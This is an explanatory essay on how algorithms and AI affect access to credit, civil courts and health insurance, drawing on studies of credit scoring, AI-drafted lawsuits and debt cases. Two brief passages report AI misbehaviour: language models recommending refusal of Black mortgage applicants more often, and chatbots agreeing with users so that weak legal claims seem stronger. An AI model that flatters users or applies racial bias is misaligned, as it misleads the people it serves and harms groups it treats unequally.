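A credit scoring model uses the records of past borrowers to estimate a new applicant's probability of default. The familiar 300 to 850 scale ranks applicants in much the same way, and many lenders set a minimum score. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) reports that, for personal loans, Goldman Sachs's consumer brand Marcus required a score of 660 and SoFi required 680.

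Where the cutoff falls depends on what the lender can charge. Suppose a lender borrows money at 4%, lends it for a year at an interest rate r, and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. If an applicant's probability of default is p, the lender breaks even when

(1 − p) × (1 + r) = 1.04

A lender that charges 13% interest can accept applicants with a default risk of up to about 8%, and one that charges 18% can accept a risk of up to about 12%. The formula also gives a break-even interest rate for each applicant, which is 9.5% for someone with a 5% risk and 15.6% for someone with a 10% risk. Real lenders also have staff to pay, which raises the break-even rate, and usually recover something from defaulters, which lowers it.

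### Two groups with the same average risk

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, and 10% of each group would default. The old model assigns all 200 people a 10% risk. A new model separates A into 80 people with a 5% risk and 20 with a 30% risk, and B into 50 people with a 5% risk and 50 with a 15% risk. The average risk in each group is still 10%.

| Cutoff | Approved with the old model | Approved with the new model |
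|---|---|---|
| 8% | Nobody | 80 of A, 50 of B |
| 12% | Everybody | 80 of A, 50 of B |

With a cutoff of 8%, 130 people can get loans under the new model and nobody could under the old one, but a gap opens between two groups that the old model treated alike. With a cutoff of 12%, the same 130 people get loans, but 70 others lose access, 50 of them in group B. The lender benefits because it expects 6.5 defaults instead of 20. On average, 56.5 of the 70 people it turns away would have repaid, including 42.5 in B.

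The lender applies the same cutoff to everyone, but B still gets fewer approvals because the model rates fewer of its members as very low risk. B may really have fewer such people, or the lender's data may describe its members poorly. If everyone in B had a thin credit file, the new model might not be able to distinguish between them and might leave all 100 at an estimated risk of 10%. A cautious lender with an 8% cutoff would then approve nobody in B, while one with a 12% cutoff would still approve everyone.

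### What happened with mortgages

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, found something similar in American mortgages. They predicted default on loans made between 2009 and 2013 using both logistic regression and machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the machine learning model. In a simple model of competing lenders, machine learning slightly increased the number of people who could get a loan but widened the differences in interest rates, both between racial groups and within them. Machine learning can widen such gaps by inferring a borrower's race from other information, but the researchers attributed most of the change to its greater flexibility in relating a borrower's characteristics to default.

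That was a simulation, but an actual policy change had a similar effect. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages, used to require human underwriters to judge its riskiest applicants, those with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. In August 2016 it began to rely more on an algorithm. Gao, Yi and Zhang, in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, found that lending to these borrowers grew a lot, with little change in default among borrowers with similar recorded characteristics. Lending grew more among non-Hispanic White borrowers and those with higher incomes. People with low credit scores also became more likely to move to areas with better-rated schools. Access to credit and the gap between groups both grew, as in the 8% row of the example.

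Better prediction can help disadvantaged groups. *Credit Scores* (2024) concludes that a machine learning score would rate low-income, young and minority consumers as better risks than they appear now. This finding may differ from that of Fuster and colleagues partly because they compared two models built from the same mortgage records, while a conventional credit score may be a weaker baseline.

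Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that lenders have historically underserved, largely because their credit files hold less information. Letting the scoring model use race or other protected characteristics would improve its precision only a little. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gap in approval rates by about half. If they are right, using a better algorithm on the same credit files will leave much of the disparity in place.

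### Clues from outside the credit file

One response is to look beyond credit bureau data. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied more than 250,000 purchases at a German online shop that let customers pay after delivery, in effect lending them money. They tested whether the traces people leave on a website, such as device type or email provider, could predict who would fail to pay. They compared models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The website traces scored 0.696, against 0.683 for the credit bureau's score, and combining the two did better than either. The traces worked about as well for customers who had no credit score.

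Scoring borrowers partly on data such as the phone they own could help people with little credit history, but it also leaves them less to contest. Borrowers can more easily dispute a payment wrongly recorded as missed than a prediction based partly on their phone.

Upstart considers applicants' education and employment as well as their credit records, and the best study of its lending is *Invisible Primes*. The study uses data on both funded and refused applicants to compare Upstart's decisions with those of a traditional model that Upstart had developed with the CFPB for reporting to regulators. The published version reports that Upstart approved 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models rejected, and offered them lower rates. Applicants who had thin files and low scores but were unlikely to default gained the most. In the 2022 draft, Di Maggio and colleagues attributed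 about two-thirds of the improvement to the extra data and one-third to the more sophisticated algorithm, which fits Blattner and Nelson's emphasis on data.

In the draft, the people whom only the traditional model would have accepted tended to be older, with longer credit histories, and were less likely to have a college degree. If every lender switched to a model like Upstart's, some of them could lose access to credit, like the 70 people in the 12% row.

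The loans seem to have helped the people who got them. Low-score borrowers whom Upstart funded were 2.8% less likely to default on their credit cards than similar applicants it refused. The researchers consider this large against an average delinquency rate of 14%, so they probably mean percentage points. The two groups could still differ in ways the data don't show, so the researchers also compared applicants just inside and just outside two of Upstart's automatic limits. Upstart refused anyone whose debts exceeded 50% of income or who had filed for bankruptcy in the past 36 months. Applicants on either side of these limits should be much alike, and the ones who could borrow did better.

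One of the three researchers worked at Upstart, though they say their agreement with the company protected their independence. The choice of baseline may not have favored Upstart, because a simpler model from a large bank would have rejected everyone with a credit score below 660.

### Cash flow and machine learning together

The most promising new source of data for credit scoring is the record of income and spending in a bank account, which lenders call cash-flow data. In the FinRegLab study *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested cash-flow data and machine learning separately and together. They linked the credit files and bank accounts of 424,546 people who had opened new credit accounts in 2018 and 2019, built several models, and compared the predictions with what happened over the next 12 months. They then simulated which applicants a lender would approve at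 different cutoffs.

| Model | Approved, 3% cutoff | Defaulters approved, 3% cutoff | Approved, 7% cutoff | Defaulters approved, 7% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit file | 65.2% | 12.4% | 81.0% | 31.8% |
| Machine learning, credit file | 67.7% | 11.2% | 81.2% | 27.2% |
| Machine learning, credit file and cash flow | 68.2% | 11.8% | 81.7% | 27.4% |

"Defaulters approved" is the share of all eventual defaulters who would have got a loan. At the 3% cutoff, which a mainstream bank might use, machine learning mainly increased approvals. At the 7% cutoff, closer to what a high-cost lender might use, it hardly changed approvals and mainly screened out defaulters. At that cutoff, a machine learning model that combined cash-flow data with an ordinary credit score lowered approvals by about two percentage points compared with using the score alone.

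At the 3% cutoff, moving from the simplest model in the table to the most advanced one narrowed the approval gap between racial and ethnic groups but widened the gap between income groups. Approvals rose from 56.7% to 60.7% for Black and Hispanic consumers and from 69.0% to 71.9% for White consumers, narrowing the gap by about one point. They rose from 40.3% to 42.0% for people with incomes of $51,000 or less and from 69.9% to 73.1% for people with higher incomes, widening the gap by about 1.5 points. Cash-flow data caused the widening, because adding it to the machine learning model reduced approvals of lower-income people, though it also reduced the number of them who got loans and then defaulted.

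People with recent serious payment problems gained the most, in proportion. Their approval rate went from 8.5% to 15.0%.

The study, which JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded, provides little evidence about the people who might need cash-flow data most. Only about 2,000 of the consumers had no conventional credit score, too few for Zhao and Cochran to report reliable results. Everyone in the data had also opened an account, so a lender had already approved them. A model that used only cash-flow data had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for a traditional score, so it could be a useful first step for people with no credit file but a poor replacement for the scores of people who have one.

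Small businesses may be a better case. FinRegLab's *Study Shows Cash Flow Data Can Expand Small Business Lending* (2025) reports that cash-flow data improved predictions for every group of borrowers, especially owners with low personal credit scores whose businesses were less than five years old.

There is much less evidence on language models. In 2024 the finance researcher Donald Bowen and three colleagues gave leading models mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical White applicants. A Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval. Telling the models to avoid bias removed most of the gap. The experiment tested only recommendations, so it doesn't show whether a language model would predict repayment well.

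### Automating the paperwork

Lenders can widen access to credit without predicting who will repay. During the pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program guaranteed $806 billion in loans to small businesses, and private lenders handled the applications. The lenders bore almost no risk if a firm failed to repay, so fear of default can't explain much about whom they chose to serve.

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms got Paycheck Protection Program loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. In an earlier version, they estimated that Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than other firms to use a fintech lender, after accounting for location, industry, loan size and approval date. When traditional banks automated their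 loan processing, they also lent more to Black-owned firms. The researchers think automation helped by making small loans worthwhile, extending lenders' reach to more places and removing human bias from decisions.

This is some of the best evidence that an incumbent can adopt a technology in a way that helps people it had served badly. The banks kept their position, and more Black-owned firms got loans from them. But in ordinary lending a bank also has to decide who is likely to repay and what to charge, and better data gives an advantage in those decisions.

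### Who keeps the gain

In the example of groups A and B, if only one lender has the new model, its rivals still see 200 people with a 10% risk and offer them all 15.6%. The lender with the new model can offer the 130 safest people 15%. On a $10,000 loan, a borrower saves about $60 a year and the lender expects a profit of $525. If a second lender gets an equally good model, competition should push the rate down towards 9.5%, and the borrower will save about $610 a year instead. The model is equally accurate in both cases, and the same people get loans.

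The rivals also end up worse off. Once the 130 safest people have gone to the lender with the better model, the other 70 have an average risk of about 19%, so a rival that lends only to them needs to charge about 29% to break even. If the rival raises its rates, the 130 have a worse alternative, and the lender with the better model can charge them more.

These prices depend on what the lender knows about risk. A lender might also learn who is unlikely to compare offers and charge those people more for the same risk. Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of personalised pricing apart, because lenders rarely reveal their risk estimates.

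Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee many American mortgages and charge lenders for the risk according to a fixed schedule. Lenders pay the same for credit risk on two borrowers in the same part of the schedule, so any difference in the borrowers' rates must come from something else. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used this comparison in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* to estimate that Latino and Black borrowers paid over $450 million a year more than equally risky borrowers on these loans and FHA loans combined.

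In a 2019 version of their paper, Bartlett and colleagues put the cost at $765 million a year. They found an extra 0.079 percentage points on loans to buy a home, or $237 a year on a $300,000 mortgage, and an extra 0.036 points on refinancing. They also found a smaller gap at fintech lenders than at face-to-face lenders. In the published version, the gap was similar for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed, and smaller only for some FHA loans. Removing the loan officer evidently did not remove the difference. In the 2019 version, they suggested that lenders might be charging more where competition was weak, or to people who shop around less.

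Other economists doubt that the gap in rates reflects unfair pricing. In a 2021 study of FHA loans, Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo argued that some borrowers pay more up front to get a lower rate, and that differences in how often people do this may explain the apparent gap.

The evidence on profits from personal loans is also mixed. Di Maggio and colleagues cite work by Itzhak Ben-David and others, who found that the average fintech lender earned much higher returns on borrowers with scores below 660 because fewer lenders compete for them. Di Maggio and colleagues did not find this large premium at Upstart, whose returns on low-score borrowers were no lower than its returns on others. Upstart also charged these borrowers less than the traditional model would have, so both the company and the borrowers seem to have gained. Di Maggio and colleagues also found that Quicken Loans, an online mortgage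 lender, earned significantly higher returns from low-score borrowers than traditional banks did.

### When lenders stop sharing

How much of the gain from algorithmic scoring a lender keeps depends heavily on whether its rivals can see the same information, and American lenders can choose what they report to credit bureaus. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) describes what happened when one item in the credit file became more valuable.

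Credit card lenders used to report how much each customer paid every month. Without that figure, a rival can learn little from a $2,000 balance. The customer might spend $2,000 a month and pay it all off, which earns her lender fees from shops, or she might carry a $2,000 debt and pay interest. An innovation then let rivals use the payment data to tell these customers apart and target the profitable ones. Card lenders responded by withholding the data. The share of card accounts with payment information fell by 53 percentage points between 2013 and 2022, while reporting on other kinds of credit didn't decline.

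Chicago Booth's *Why Your Credit Report Stopped Showing Your Card Payments* reports that missing data on card payments makes credit scores less accurate. The researchers calculate that consumers therefore pay more and can borrow less on car loans, mortgages and cards. They also found that competition increased after regulators required card lenders to report credit limits in 2010, and they expect a rule requiring lenders to report payments to increase competition too.

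This comes closer to showing entrenchment than any of the accuracy studies. Better prediction made a piece of data more valuable to competitors, and the firms that had it withheld it for years. A right to share account data, like the one American regulators are still rewriting, would let customers supply some of the missing information themselves.

Making data public can also hurt applicants who look risky. Foley and co-authors studied a case in Chile in which a non-bank lender sold its credit card customers to a bank, which let other banks see how those customers had repaid. Other banks gave them higher credit limits. The lender raised limits for its existing customers, but it began to favour safer-looking applicants when issuing new cards. A lender that takes a chance on someone with no record can hope to earn the money back once she proves reliable. It has less reason to take that chance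 if rivals can see her record and lure her away.

### Why approval rates don't measure power

Higher approvals and lower interest rates don't show whether a lender's advantage over its borrowers has grown. That depends on what other lenders would have offered the same people, and researchers seldom see those offers. The Upstart study had to use a model to represent traditional lenders, and Zhao and Cochran's simulation held prices and competition fixed.

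Another difficulty is that most of these studies compare two models at one moment, as though every lender could switch at once. Large lenders might adopt machine learning first and keep their lead, or vendors might sell similar models to everyone. We can't tell which is happening now from mortgage data covering 2009 to 2013.

The researchers also did not follow rejected applicants to see whether they could get an error corrected, or whether they found out which piece of information had counted against them. People wrongly rejected by a more accurate model might find it harder to get the decision corrected, because the lender has more reason to trust the model.

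A regulator with access to loan records could test whether machine learning changes lenders' power over borrowers by comparing borrowers of similar risk at lenders that adopted it in different years. It would need each borrower's interest rate, the lender's expected cost and the best offer available elsewhere, from before adoption until several years after. If rates fell but the gap between price and cost kept growing, borrowers would be paying less while their lender became harder to leave.

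## Courts: what happens when both sides can use AI

In a lawsuit, both sides and the judge can use AI, whereas a loan applicant rarely has her own scoring model. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to draft a complaint for little or no money. Weaker parties should therefore be more likely to benefit from AI in court than elsewhere.

### More people suing without a lawyer

Many more Americans are taking cases to federal court on their own. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' cases. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share was 11.4% in the year to September 2023, then rose to 14.5% the next year and 16.8% the year after.

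Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. The number of self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015 to 2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Plaintiffs choose to go to court, so easier drafting can bring in people who would otherwise have let the matter drop, whereas a defendant like the woman in Los Angeles is in court whether or not she can draft anything. Growth was largest in the kinds of cases where people already often represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and almost absent in patent and securities cases.

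These cases also make more work for the courts. A docket entry is a line in the court's record for a motion, response, order or hearing. In spring 2025, a self-represented case generated 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. There were also many more such cases, so their total entries per court rose by 158%. Cases with lawyers on both sides went from 18.2 entries to 22.5, probably in part because lawyers use AI too.

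Outcomes barely changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63%, up from 60%, and fewer than 1% ended in a clear win. The share that settled rose from 20% to 23%. Because the number of cases had also roughly doubled, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. This is some of the better evidence that AI helps people get something out of the courts, though the records don't show how much anyone received.

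None of this proves that AI caused the rise. Shah and Levy acknowledge that they can only compare the years before and after ChatGPT's release, because it became available to everyone at once and left no group without access. Other things changed in the same period. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites record household debt and the retreat of federal regulators, including 42 enforcement actions that the CFPB had dismissed or rolled back by October 2025. People whom a regulator no longer protects may sue for themselves. The response also notes that self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT.

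Economic hardship doesn't explain everything either. It should also have increased the number of self-represented defendants, but that number fell. This comparison is limited because most debt suits go to state courts.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown's critic objects that nobody had tested the detector on legal writing, but one false alarm in 800 complaints is a fairly good test of how often it mistakes human legal writing for AI. The critic also wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as coming from self-represented plaintiffs, when lawyers wrote many of them. The result shows that AI now writes a good share of complaints, but not how many of the people who used it would have sued anyway.

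State courts handle over 90% of American cases, and the first measurements there show the same pattern. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford finding that over a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI-assisted writing.

### How the AI-drafted complaints fared

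In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found a similar rise in federal filings, then looked at what happened to complaints that seemed to come from a chatbot. The sample was 12,842 complaints from people representing themselves, mostly about civil rights or rights under other federal statutes. Nobody recorded who had used AI, so Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints not on standard court forms, the share scoring above the threshold for AI-like prose rose by about 14 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

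The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 for the others. More of them also came from people who seemed to be suing for the first time. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others.

Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are good at legal prose but worse at setting out facts that make a claim plausible, which is what federal judges look for at this stage. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so someone with a weak claim may become more confident in it. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports attorneys' accounts of mortgage companies facing suits full of invented citations and long-discredited arguments.

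The dismissal rate can rise even when AI helps the people who use it. Suppose that without AI, 100 people would sue and judges would dismiss 54 of their cases. With AI, judges dismiss only 50 of those cases, but 50 more people with weaker claims also sue, and judges dismiss 40 of theirs. The dismissal rate rises from 54% to 60%, although AI helped some of the original plaintiffs and ten of the new plaintiffs' cases were not dismissed.

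The method could mislead in other ways. Someone who used a chatbot carefully and rewrote its draft would probably escape the flag, so the comparison may partly measure how careful people are. Weak cases also tend to end sooner, and many recent cases are still open. The win rates, 6.4% for flagged complaints and 8.4% for the rest, are almost useless as evidence, because only 47 flagged cases had reached a clear judgment and three of those were wins. All of these complaints date from 2025 or earlier, when chatbots were considerably worse.

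### Debt cases, where few defendants answer

In debt collection, the plaintiff is usually a company, and a small number of companies file most of the cases. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* reports the ten largest filers' share of debt suits in six states.

| State | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 27.7% | 47.4% |
| Virginia | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| Wisconsin | 37.4% | 49.2% |
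| Minnesota | 53.2% | 66.4% |
| Connecticut | 63.9% | 80.2% |
| North Dakota | 66.7% | 67.9% |

The debt buyer LVNV Funding filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019, and brought 23% of the 2025 debt suits in the four states with data, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts. The total number of debt suits also grew. St. Louis County, Missouri, had nearly twice as many in 2025 as in 2019.

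Automation is a plausible cause of the recent rise in contract cases, but the evidence for it is thin. The National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves the courts, found that filings in these cases, which include debt suits, rose 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, more than other kinds of civil case. The center suggested that AI was part of the reason, because it makes filing easier for debt collectors. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, too late to explain that year's larger increase. Older software might explain it, since collectors had long used it to produce complaints from spreadsheets. Courts were also recovering from the pandemic, and people owed more, which could have raised filings too.

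The table suggests that something favoured the largest companies in particular. If the only change had been that more people fell behind on their bills, small creditors should have filed more suits too, and the top ten's share need not have changed. Filing software costs about as much to build for 1,000 cases as for 100,000, which would favour big filers. Buying up more old debt would also favour them, and LVNV may have both built such software and bought more debt.

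A defendant can use the same chatbots as the party suing her, but they help only if she uses them before the deadline. Many defendants don't recognise the name of the company suing them, and few respond. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* describes a Los Angeles tenant who moved out and stopped paying rent after his ceiling collapsed. His landlord sued, and he missed a deadline in the fine print. He may well have had a good defence, and a chatbot could have told him about the deadline if he had thought to ask.

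Laws against practising law without a licence also limit who may give legal help. New York has a form that lets a debt defendant answer by ticking boxes, but one of the boxes invokes "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and, fearing that this broke the law, sued for protection. A federal judge granted it, but an appeals court overturned the order, in part because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. Companies that offer AI tools for the same purpose face the same uncertainty.

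### Checking the debt buyer's paperwork

When a defendant doesn't answer a lawsuit, only the court can check the claim. The Pew Charitable Trusts reports that courts in California, Connecticut and Minnesota may not be thoroughly examining the proof those states require debt collectors to file. The Los Angeles court's work with Stanford on the Default Assistant is the most promising response so far. Pew cites preliminary evaluations in which reviewers with AI support made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time.

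Worledge and colleagues reported a 6.0% gain in accuracy, which looks much smaller than Pew's figures mostly because it measures the rise in correct judgments rather than the fall in errors. The unaided law students judged about 88% of the legal requirements correctly, and the students with the assistant about 94%. Errors fell from about 12 in 100 to about 6, a drop of roughly 45%. Pew's figures may also come from an earlier stage of the project. The team's first paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), covered an audit of 100 cases instead of 188.

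The design was sound for a simulation. The researchers randomly assigned students to work with or without the assistant and put the two groups in separate rooms. Each student had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 real files from finished cases. Three research assistants set the answer key by majority vote on each requirement. But nobody's money depended on the result, no judge took part, and the software marked any requirement a student hadn't reached after ten minutes as satisfied.

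It is less clear that the gains would go to defendants. In 11 of the reviews, the file had a defect serious enough to bar judgment. Unaided students caught eight and students with the assistant caught nine. The assistant helped more where the debt buyer had asked for too much money. Students caught 17 of 18 such cases with it and 11 without it. Much of the remaining improvement came from students who stopped rejecting valid claims, which helps the debt buyer. That is also good, since a fair court should accept valid claims as well as catch flawed ones.

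Unlike the students, the court's staff rarely reject a request. A tool that points out missing documents could therefore help defendants more in the real court than it did in the simulation. But hurried staff might instead keep approving nearly everything, only faster. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on points that unaided students got right.

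Only a field trial in a working court can settle this. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes a planned trial on eviction cases, also in Los Angeles, that will test AI error checks, redesigned notices and referrals to legal help. The notices might matter most, because they could reach tenants before they lose by default.

The debt project also bears on Weizenbaum's argument that computers preserve institutions that would otherwise have to change. Worledge and colleagues report that several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, even though it would take more work to apply. If software saves time on dates and addresses, the court might have time to apply the stricter rule. Debt buyers would adapt, but defendants would be better off if the buyers did so by obtaining proof that the debt is real and the amount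 is right. However, the researchers worry that building court procedure around software will make the law harder to change later, and they have no solution.

Defendants can see what the Default Assistant is supposed to check because the requirements are in a statute, but they can learn much less about Learned Hand, the tool that helps draft rulings. LAist reports that the Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. A judge who edits an AI draft doesn't have to disclose that AI was used, and a litigant can't challenge a drafting error she doesn't know about.

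### When both sides write more

Curl and colleagues argue that AI won't automatically make winning cheaper, even if it makes legal work very cheap. They distinguish outputs, such as motions and briefs, from outcomes, such as a dismissal or a good settlement. In an adversarial case, the outcome depends on how each side's work compares with the other's. If both sides write more and better, neither gets ahead, and each needs more work to reach the same result.

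Their main example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The side that holds the documents pays to search them and would prefer to reveal little. Each side can therefore raise the other's costs, one by asking for too much and the other by burying relevant documents among irrelevant ones. Computers made searching faster but also multiplied the documents to search. Large companies reported that their average spending on major litigation rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, and a trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties exchange over 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

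These figures come from companies and lawyers who want narrower discovery, and much else changed between 2000 and 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence doesn't support firm claims about cause. Engstrom and Gelbach hope that software that sorts documents by relevance will eventually lower the cost of discovery, but they don't think it's guaranteed.

Whether the gains cancel depends on how much AI helps each side, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose that in a dispute over a $2,000 debt, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal work. An hour's worth of competent work costs the debt buyer $10, because the buyer repeats the same work thousands of times, and costs the defendant $90 in time and trouble. Each side adds work until another hour would cost more than the expected gain.

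| | Cost per hour's work (defendant / debt buyer) | Hours' worth of work (defendant / debt buyer) | Each side spends | Defendant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $90 / $10 | 2 / 18 | $180 | 10% |
| AI cuts both costs by 90% | $9 / $1 | 20 / 180 | $180 | 10% |
| AI cuts hers by 90% and the debt buyer's by half | $9 / $5 | 51 / 92 | $459 | 36% |

The second row shows what Curl and colleagues predict. Legal work costs a tenth as much, both sides spend as much as before, the defendant's chances are the same, and the court has 200 hours' worth of argument to read instead of 20. In the third row, the defendant does much better because AI has helped the novice more than the expert. She comes out $255 ahead on average. Before, she came out only $20 ahead, and most people would sensibly not bother for that amount.

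The third row may be more accurate for debt cases, since the big filers automated their paperwork years ago and have less left to save. But a company can also buy a stronger AI model than its opponent's, as Kulveit expects, and then her advantage would shrink. The calculation also leaves out the merits of the case. If the debt is too old to sue on, one correct sentence should win, however much the debt buyer writes. An arms race matters more where the answer depends on argument than where someone can look it up. Curl and colleagues accept something like this when they exempt work with no opponent, such as estate planning.

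Even if the parties' costs fall to nothing, judges still have to decide the cases. The law professor Yonathan Arbel, whom Curl and colleagues cite, predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation two to five times. Judges could respond by making it harder to get into court, which would hurt people without lawyers first. They could take longer, or leave more to assistants, as some state courts already do with debt cases. They could also use AI themselves. Curl and colleagues mention an early report that AI is helping Brazilian courts decide cases faster. In the United States, according to Shah and Levy, interim guidance prevents federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. While that guidance lasts, AI will speed up litigants' work but mostly not the work of federal judges.

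The law professor Benjamin Barton and the federal judge Stephanos Bibas take a more hopeful position in their 2017 book *Rebooting Justice*. They think ordinary people with ordinary disputes mostly need simpler procedures, including online ones, and that courts should save lawyers for the cases where they matter most. The book came out well before chatbots, but its approach offers an answer to the arms race, since a short form and a few factual questions leave less room for either side to outwrite the other. Curl and colleagues hold a similar view. They want clearer rules on who may give legal help, judges who manage cases more actively, and perhaps an optional AI arbitrator for people who would rather have a quick answer. The disagreement is mostly about whether courts will reform themselves without being forced to, and the record on debt cases isn't encouraging.

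### What judges did with risk scores

Criminal courts adopted algorithms earlier, and their experience shows how much the results depend on the judge. Many American courts use a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider such a score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

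The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the change produced only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. The economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same moderate risk. In later work on Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases, perhaps because it protected them from blame if someone they released later did something terrible.

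Reformers had hoped that the scores would check the judges' discretion, but the judges decided when to let the scores count. A good recommendation from the Default Assistant may therefore do little if a judge or clerk has reasons to ignore it, and in a busy court, approving a doubtful file is still the quickest option. A court could publish how often its staff overrule the tool, and in whose favour.

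### Who holds the legal data

An AI tool for lawyers needs the text of the law and a way to tell which cases are still valid precedent. American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but the best-organised collections belong to Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and its main rival, LexisNexis. Westlaw's editors write a short summary, or headnote, for each point of law in a case.

Ross Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to build an AI search engine for case law, asked Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, for a licence. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross would be a competitor. Ross then trained its system partly on memos that a contractor had written using Westlaw's headnotes, and Thomson Reuters sued. Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* that Ross had infringed copyright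 in more than 2,000 headnotes and that this wasn't fair use, largely because Ross meant to compete with Westlaw. An appeals court agreed that year to hear an early appeal.

Other firms have made deals with the owners of the legal databases. Casetext, which had built an AI legal assistant, sold itself to Thomson Reuters for $650 million in 2023. Harvey, one of the best-funded legal AI companies, formed an alliance with LexisNexis in 2025 that gives Harvey's users access to LexisNexis's cases and citation service. LexisNexis's parent company had already invested in Harvey. Teece and Gans would predict this kind of negotiated access, since Harvey needs something that would take decades to build. For now, Harvey's customers get a better product. Their future prices will depend partly on what LexisNexis charges Harvey when the contract comes up for renewal.

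This contest matters less to someone fighting a debt suit than to law firms, because she can learn about a four-year time limit without Westlaw's headnotes. She would gain more from court filings, which could show how often a particular debt buyer loses when people answer its suits. The filings are public but hard to get in bulk. The federal courts charge for documents online, and Shah and Levy had complete docket feeds from only 54 of the 94 district courts. Both they and Cohen-Sasson relied for the text of complaints on a free archive where volunteers upload documents they have bought. Those volunteers are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers, so the archive has few papers from people without lawyers. State records are even patchier, which is why Pew could give LVNV's share of debt suits for only four states.

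## Insurers: automated denials and automated appeals

Unlike a judge in a debt case, a health insurer reviewing a claim is usually deciding whether to spend its own money. Insurers also decide far more cases than courts do. In Medicare Advantage alone, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, insurers ruled on 52.8 million requests for treatment in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers in 16 states, and 84% said they used AI somewhere in their business.

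### From the doctor's request to the outside reviewer

Prior authorisation means that an insurer must approve a treatment in advance or it won't pay. The doctor's office sends codes for the treatment and the diagnosis, and often some medical records. Software compares the request with the insurer's rules and approves the simple cases. A nurse or another clinician reviews the rest, and usually only a doctor may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. Many insurers say that their software can approve requests but not refuse them. Even then, the software affects which patients' requests get closer scrutiny.

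Insurers review claims after treatment, when the hospital sends its bill. If they refuse to pay, the hospital and sometimes the patient are left with an unpaid bill, whereas a patient who does not get prior authorisation often goes without the treatment.

A Medicare Advantage insurer that rejects a patient's appeal has to send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does nothing more. Patients in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes) and in plans sold on the federal marketplace don't get this independent review automatically.

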